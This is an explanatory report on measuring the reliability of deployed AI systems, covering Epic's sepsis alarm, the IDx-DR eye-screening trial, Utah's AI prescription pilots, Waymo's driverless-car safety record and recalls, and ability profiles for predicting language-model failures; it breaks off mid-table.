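Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the alarm's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of the stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the alarm had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%.

In 1,000 such stays, 70 patients would develop sepsis. The alarm would flag 23 of them and miss 47. It would also flag 17% of the other 930, which is 158 false alarms. Only 23 of the 181 alarms, or 13%, would be right. (The study's own figure is 12%, because the unrounded sepsis rate was 6.6%.)

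Researchers often summarise a model's performance with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review, notes that the study also found poor calibration, so a doctor could not treat a score as the patient's actual risk.

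Even the correct alarms often came too late to be useful. Among 2,552 patients with sepsis, the alarm flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly.

One likely reason is that the formula used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor was worried. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in 63% when it could use only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The article concludes that the model had learned to detect doctors' suspicion instead of patients' physiology. Some of the drop would be expected of any model, because early prediction is harder, but the 53% figure gives little sign that the model could warn of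 sepsis independently of doctors.

At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alarms in 2023. That seems fairly sensible when most alarms are wrong, but it means staff will probably ignore some correct ones too.

### A trial with pass marks

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at ten primary care practices. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease, and could fully analyse the results of 819. The system had to find anyone with more than mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) or with swelling at the centre of the retina.

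IDx, the company that sells the system, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff founded the company. Several features of the design limited how much they could influence the result. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the company away from it until the end. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the system's answers.

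The researchers had also set the pass marks in advance, after discussing them with the FDA. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and the targets were 85% and 82.5%. The system achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

The sensitivity figure is based on the 198 people who had the disease, of whom the system found 173. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial shows convincingly that sensitivity is above 75%, but it does not rule out a true sensitivity slightly below the 85% target.

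Among the people the system flagged, 73% had the disease. This is a much higher share than for the sepsis alarm, partly because about a quarter of the trial's participants had the disease. If only 7% had had it, the rate of sepsis in the sepsis study, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 41%. False alarms are also less of a burden here, since each one leads to an examination by an eye specialist. The sepsis model computes a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse may have to deal with the same patient's alarms all day.

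The system missed the disease in 25 of the 581 people it cleared. Most of these were milder cases. It found 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

Abràmoff and colleagues accounted for the people they had to leave out. The system flagged the photographs of 33 people as too poor to judge, and ten of those people had the disease. Another 40 people had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the system had been wrong about all 40, it would still have passed, with a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8%.

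An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower figure in the trial to novice photographers, a less selected group of patients and a stricter standard. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same flat photographs that the system saw, so they could not count swelling that those photographs did not show. A later Dutch study, described in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, found a sensitivity of 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard, so even a well-measured accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used.

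The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for the kind of patient in the trial, adults of 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the system, now called LumineticsCore, is in more than 1,000 clinics by its manufacturer's count. The manufacturer accepts liability for the system's diagnoses. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a later randomised trial in which an autonomous AI raised eye-screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100%. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, so higher completion may matter more to patients than a few points of sensitivity.

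### Why a model can fail at a new hospital

A retina looks much the same in Iowa and in Georgia, but a hospital record reflects how the staff work as well as how ill the patient is. If one hospital orders a certain blood test for everyone and another orders it only for patients who look unwell, the same entry means different things at the two hospitals. Hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are and in when sepsis begins. These differences are distribution shifts, and a model with fixed weights cannot adjust to them.

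*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the first model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% in two county emergency departments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several studies.

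Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and replaces the fixed formula with a large set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the first version at every site and on every measure, although hundreds of small trees are much harder to read than one formula. Better labels and local training probably explain the improvement.

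The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that flags 60% of cases | AUROC | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
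| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but its alarms were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer among its patients. No hospital could have learned this from another hospital's results, or from Epic's own tests, which gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

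In Michigan, the first version had a sensitivity of 33% at the same specificity, 83%. The new version therefore catches nearly twice the share of cases, but about seven in eight of the patients it flags still do not develop sepsis. The comparison is not exact, because the later study left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Those patients met the criteria within an hour of the start of their evaluation and had no blood count yet, and the model is unreliable without one.

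The count of false alarms also depends on whether a study evaluates whole hospital stays or individual predictions. Scoring each stay by its highest prediction measures only whether the model ever warned about the right patients, but nurses deal with predictions one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version by stay and 0.62 by prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

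A hospital can get its own figures by running a model with its alarms turned off and comparing the scores with what happens to patients. It can then choose a threshold and work out how many staff it needs to answer the alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend this general kind of local validation, along with rules that silence repeat alarms. Silencing repeats reduces the number of alarms but cannot make the remaining ones more accurate.

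Silent validation shows how a model performs on a hospital's patients at the time, but those patients can change afterwards. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alarms because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, but also notes that accurate alarms can overwhelm a hospital when so many patients are gravely ill. To distinguish these explanations, a hospital has to track how often alarms are right as well as how many there are.

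Once doctors act on a model, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers define sepsis partly by those orders, so an alarm can be counted as correct partly because of the treatment it prompted. Early treatment may also prevent sepsis, in which case a useful alarm counts as false. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed level after the model's version changed, which makes the first problem less likely to be large. Their study did not test whether the model saves lives.

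By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version in real time, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first.

### The asthma rule

The best argument for looking inside a medical model comes from a 1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

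Another model, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because doctors, knowing that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, often sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have deprived them of the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers could not tell what else the neural network had picked up, so they decided against using it on patients.

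An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so a model would have scored better by rating asthma patients as low risk. More test data of the same kind would only have made the researchers more confident in the model.

Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up separate curves, one for each fact about the patient, plus a few for pairs of facts. A doctor can look at the asthma curve and correct it. On the pneumonia data from the 1990s, this readable model performed slightly better than a random forest, a common type of opaque model, with an AUROC of 0.858 compared with 0.846.

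### Validation or explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) generalises from cases like this. Rudin objects to building an opaque model and then attaching an explanation to it, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants models that people can understand from the start, and argues that these are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure.

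In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London replies, in effect, that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories of disease have often led to useless or harmful treatments. London argues that patients need evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a defined task. This view is close to reliabilism, and IDx-DR's trial provided roughly the kind of evidence this view requires.

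*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021), reaches a similar conclusion from the failures of explanation tools. A heat map laid over a chest X-ray can show which part of the image influenced the result, but not what about that part mattered. Doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want developers to focus on thorough validation, including at other hospitals.

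Rudin would agree about the heat maps, which are explanations added afterwards. The disagreement is about whether an equally accurate readable model exists for the task, and whether validation would find the dangerous errors without one. Such a model often exists when the input is a table of patient facts, but it is much less clear whether one exists when the input is a photograph.

On the second, the asthma rule is a serious problem for London's side but doesn't refute it. London could say that the researchers had validated the wrong thing. The hospital planned to use the model to decide who went home, so the proper test was a trial of that policy, with deaths as the outcome. But such a trial could reveal the error only through the deaths of patients with asthma, whereas reading the rule was faster and harmed nobody. The trial might also miss the error if it included few of these patients.

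But reading a model's rules exposes an error only if an expert recognises it. Doctors know that asthma is bad for someone with pneumonia, but a false rule about a less familiar combination of blood results might look sensible to them. Epic's first model also shows that a readable formula doesn't protect anyone if the people who could spot the problem don't see the formula. A list of inputs that included antibiotic orders would have been enough to make a doctor ask how early the warnings came, even without a mechanistic explanation.

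IDx-DR falls between the two positions. It has separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs. Most of the detectors are neural networks that nobody can read in detail, but each was built to find a known sign. This helped in looking for a cause when the trial showed more false alarms in people under 65. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the system can mistake a reflective membrane, common in younger eyes, for fatty deposits.

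### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions for it. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The system can choose only from approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, and the state calls these rules "hard stops".

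ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of decreasing oversight, based on the company's description. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. For up to 500 patients after that, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case later, at least weekly. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human.

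Whether the system moves to the next stage depends on its record, not just on how much time has passed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* require that doctors have agreed with at least 95% of its decisions and that it has missed no hard stops. According to the company, there must also have been no serious side effects, and the state must approve each move in writing. A critical failure or a severe side effect would return every prescription to human review.

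These are sensible rules, but the numbers of patients are small. If none of 100 patients has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the 3/n rule. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%, or one in 167. If the creams seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a study of 500 patients would have about a 5% chance of including even one case. The main evidence that such harm is rare comes from decades of use of the drugs themselves.

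The requirement on hard stops is weaker than it looks, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop test it. If ten of the first 100 applicants were pregnant or had severe acne, stopping all ten would still be consistent with the system missing up to 26% of such people. Testers could learn far more, without risk to anyone, by running several hundred invented patients who should be refused through the system. Utah says independent auditors will stress-test the system's guardrails, which could fill this gap if they run enough cases.

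Agreement with doctors is also an uncertain measure. If doctors agreed with exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases. But doctors also disagree with one another. Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI policy office, has presented early data from a separate Utah pilot in which reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, though a shared mistake would also count as agreement.

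That other pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. Spread evenly, 250 prescriptions would have been little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance. If none of the 250 showed a failure, that would limit the group's failure rate to about 1.2%. Under the old rule, good results for most drugs could have hidden dangerous failures in a few.

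The legal position of the acne system is less settled. Utah's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months, disclaims any endorsement and forbids the company from limiting its liability for harm. But the contract can relax only Utah's rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether the FDA had cleared it. IDx-DR had to be tested in a trial for the FDA before it could be used commercially on patients.

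In the last stage, the monthly sample will be slow to reveal rare errors. A mistake in one prescription per 1,000 would turn up in a 10% sample about once for every 10,000 prescriptions issued. Doctors will see cases much sooner when a patient reports a side effect. But someone whose rosacea the system misdiagnosed as acne may decide the cream doesn't work and stop using the app.

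## Waymo's driverless cars: measuring reliability on the road

About a quarter of the people in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, so 819 participants were enough to estimate how often the system missed it. Fatal car crashes are so rare that a comparable test of a driverless car would take hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs a taxi service with nobody at the wheel, and its cars have now driven about that far. They have far fewer crashes than human drivers, but they have failed in ways nobody discovered until the cars were in daily use.

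### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the 3/n rule gives the distance the cars must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher:

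n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on the road has already released them, so the proof would come too late to inform the decision to release.

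A clean run of that length would show only that the cars were no worse than people. Showing that they are better usually takes far more driving, because testers have to tell two similar counts apart. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, then over 5 billion miles they would have about 43 deaths where human drivers would have 54. A count of 43 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √43, or 6.6. The gap of 11 is about 1.645 standard deviations, which is the least that a one-sided test at 95% confidence accepts. In general, if H is the human rate and λ is the cars' rate, the distance is

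n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

The formula squares the difference between the rates, so halving a small improvement roughly quadruples the distance. Even after 5 billion miles, the cars would have only an even chance of passing, because their count would exceed 43 by chance about half the time. They would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance, or 215 billion if they were only 5% safer than people.

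### The record after 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
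| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table are recalculated from the counts and treat the human crash rate as exact.

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only data on passenger vehicles and the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. With these adjustments, human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city.

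The researchers comparing Waymo with human drivers also count the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles count toward the human rate, whereas a crash involving a Waymo usually adds only one vehicle to Waymo's rate. Counting each collision between two human drivers once would make the human rate look about 40% too low.

Waymo's researchers say the cars have not yet driven far enough to detect a difference in the rate of deaths, which are rare, so they count deaths together with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles, and even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is not the right benchmark for city streets.

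### Objections to the comparison

Waymo operates the cars and also conducts the comparison, which is a reason for caution. It replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, that anyone can download the data, and that its methods have passed peer review.

Some of Waymo's choices affect the results. Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to match. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figure for serious crashes needs no such correction, but it is based on only three cases, and Waymo lists a case as unknown if it has not yet obtained the police report. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

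The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober drivers travel. A study with the insurer Swiss Re made a harder comparison, with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. This largely addresses the concern about old cars, but not the one about drunk drivers.

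Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which may reduce injuries because fewer people are in them. But their airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

The overall average hides large differences between types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human rate. Rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it, and they make up 88 of the 183 crashes. Waymo does not report in its summary how often its car was in front.

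A more basic limitation is that the comparison covers only crashes. The Verge Today notes that blocked intersections and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the federal data. A car that drives past a stopped school bus appears in the data only if it hits something.

### Evidence before a release

Waymo cannot wait for crash statistics before it releases new software, so it relies on other evidence. Its engineers simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with the Waymo software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second result is more informative, because a car that keeps to the speed limit would seldom start such a conflict. Waymo also compares the software's reactions with a model of how a sober driver already looking at the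 danger would react.

On a closed course, engineers can stage a dangerous situation with real vehicles, such as a car running a red light. They can also use these tests to check whether a simulated car brakes and steers like a real one.

Expansion to new places provides further evidence if it happens in stages. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must give approval before a company can expand the area where its driverless cars operate (CPUC, 2026). In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo that includes San Diego and Sacramento. Each new city is a distribution shift, and starting small limits the harm while engineers learn what is different there.

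Waymo brings its evidence together in a *safety case*, a written argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and presents evidence that the system meets them. It later uses the crash record to check whether this process works. A safety case can draw on much more than mileage, but it can cover only the hazards people have thought of. Replaying human crashes tests how the software handles people's mistakes, but a driverless car can make different ones.

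### Stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety. The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. The new predictions sometimes caused the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

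Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such cases, and corrected the software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December Waymo formally recalled the faulty version, reporting 12 citations and no collisions.

Outsiders had noticed the problem too. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta. Since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought earlier cases were very likely. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so.

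Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the correction. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

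This failure would have looked the same as the earlier ones to a child at the kerb, but it had a different cause. The car had sent the right question to a human and the human check had failed, so correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented this.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny (2026). Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 case in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

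### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that they should go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many requests came in at once that the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply.

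An example with invented numbers shows how a backlog can build suddenly. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 800 cars each send a request every 30 minutes, about 27 requests arrive each minute and waits are short. If each car sends one every 15 minutes, about 53 arrive each minute and the queue grows by about 13 a minute. Neither a test of one car nor a power cut on a few streets would reveal this problem. Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages.

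Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for ordinary reasons such as traffic. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times without getting an effective response.

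Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m., nearly an hour after the requests began to surge. It has since added an alert for such surges and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power.

Critics wanted more than a fix for power cuts. Stanford CIS observed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which may be hard to resolve if a company manages each car independently. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. The city asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to make data on stalled cars public. Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address.

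### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Two more failures led to recalls in 2026. On faster roads, a car could slow down for standing water and then drive into it. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. In May, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, according to SFist (2026).

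Waymo's cars could also enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. An operator who knows which conditions cause a failure can often avoid them long before engineers fix the underlying fault.

Restricting the cars works only if the operator can tell when it is safe to lift the restriction. On 17 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was controlling traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems.

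Waymo then filed two recalls, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. But its safety record could not have reassured the DMV, because the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

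### What an update does to the old record

Waymo's cars drove the 271 million miles on many versions of the software. Waymo's researchers pool the data from all versions because splitting it would leave too few crashes per version to analyse. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how much harm the cars have prevented so far, but the next passenger will ride with the newest version, which may be more or less safe than the average across versions.

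A new version needs time to build its own safety record. Human drivers would have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on these streets, so a new version must drive about 14 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in October 2025, that would take seven weeks. The version with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it, so it could just about have passed this test even though its cars were driving past school buses.

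Rates of more common crashes can be measured sooner. In two weeks at the same pace, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their past rate, about three, so a software version that had lost most of this advantage would soon be noticeable. Driving the 275 million miles needed to assess deaths would take more than two and a half years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

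The driving record of earlier versions is still some evidence of how a new version will drive, since an update changes only part of the software and Waymo tests each version before releasing it. But the school-bus fault came from an old feature that became dangerous when engineers changed something else, so checking only the new part could not have ruled it out. Replaying old situations in simulation would have caught the fault only if those situations included a car waiting for a school bus in the circumstances that triggered it.

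A record can also go out of date even if the software stays the same. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. By the time of the San Francisco power cut, the fleet had grown too large for them.

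## Predicting which tasks a language model will fail

Waymo's cars do one job, so their crash record is a fair guide to the risk of the next trip. But people use language models for tasks nobody has tested them on, from tax questions to week-long programming projects, and need some other way to predict whether the model will fail. Researchers have tried to do this from behaviour alone, either by rating what each task demands of a model or by measuring how long the task takes a person.

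### Why an average score is a poor guide

Developers usually report a model's ability as its score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that many models attempt. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Anyone relying on that score alone has to give an easy question and a very hard one the same 79.8% chance of being answered correctly, so they can do no better than guessing at random when they try to tell which questions the model will fail.

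The average also depends on the mix of questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B averaged 62% on about 3,800 questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science. If testers repeated the 699 hardest of these questions 500 times each, the average would drop below 40%, even though the model would be the same.

Many benchmarks don't measure exactly what their names suggest. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also relies heavily on several other abilities, so a model could fail because it lacks any one of them. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they hardly distinguish a fairly good model from a very good one.

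A high average score doesn't guarantee good work either. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, each running from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. Another rates how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised a familiar one. The last rates how long a competent person would need to answer. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more skill at arithmetic. Without a scale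 for length, the extra difficulty would look like a demand for more skill.

A separate percentage records how hard the answer is to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

In one classic puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally isn't watching, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, using a written description and three sample questions for each level. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on joint ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

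To build a model's *ability profile*, the researchers run it on all the questions and then look at one scale at a time. At each level of that scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure probably reflects the ability they want to measure. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

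where d is the question's demand, a is the model's ability and k sets how sharply success falls as demand rises. When d equals a, the chance of success is 50%. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should answer about half the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Adding hard questions to the test should not change this figure much, because it doesn't change the success rate at each level.

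In a profile shortened to four abilities, a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task requires level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. This explains the failure in a way a user can act on, though the explanation isn't mechanistic. If the model lacks knowledge, for instance, the user can supply the relevant documents.

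Across the profiles of 15 models, scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better on logic and arithmetic, even when they were small. A small reasoning model is therefore a better choice for a logic puzzle than for an obscure point of law.

### How well the ratings predict success

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained an *assessor*, a program that uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer it correctly. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text instead. One was a version of Llama fine-tuned to do this, and the other used standard numerical summaries of the words. The table gives each assessor's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a question the model got right above one the model got wrong.

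| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
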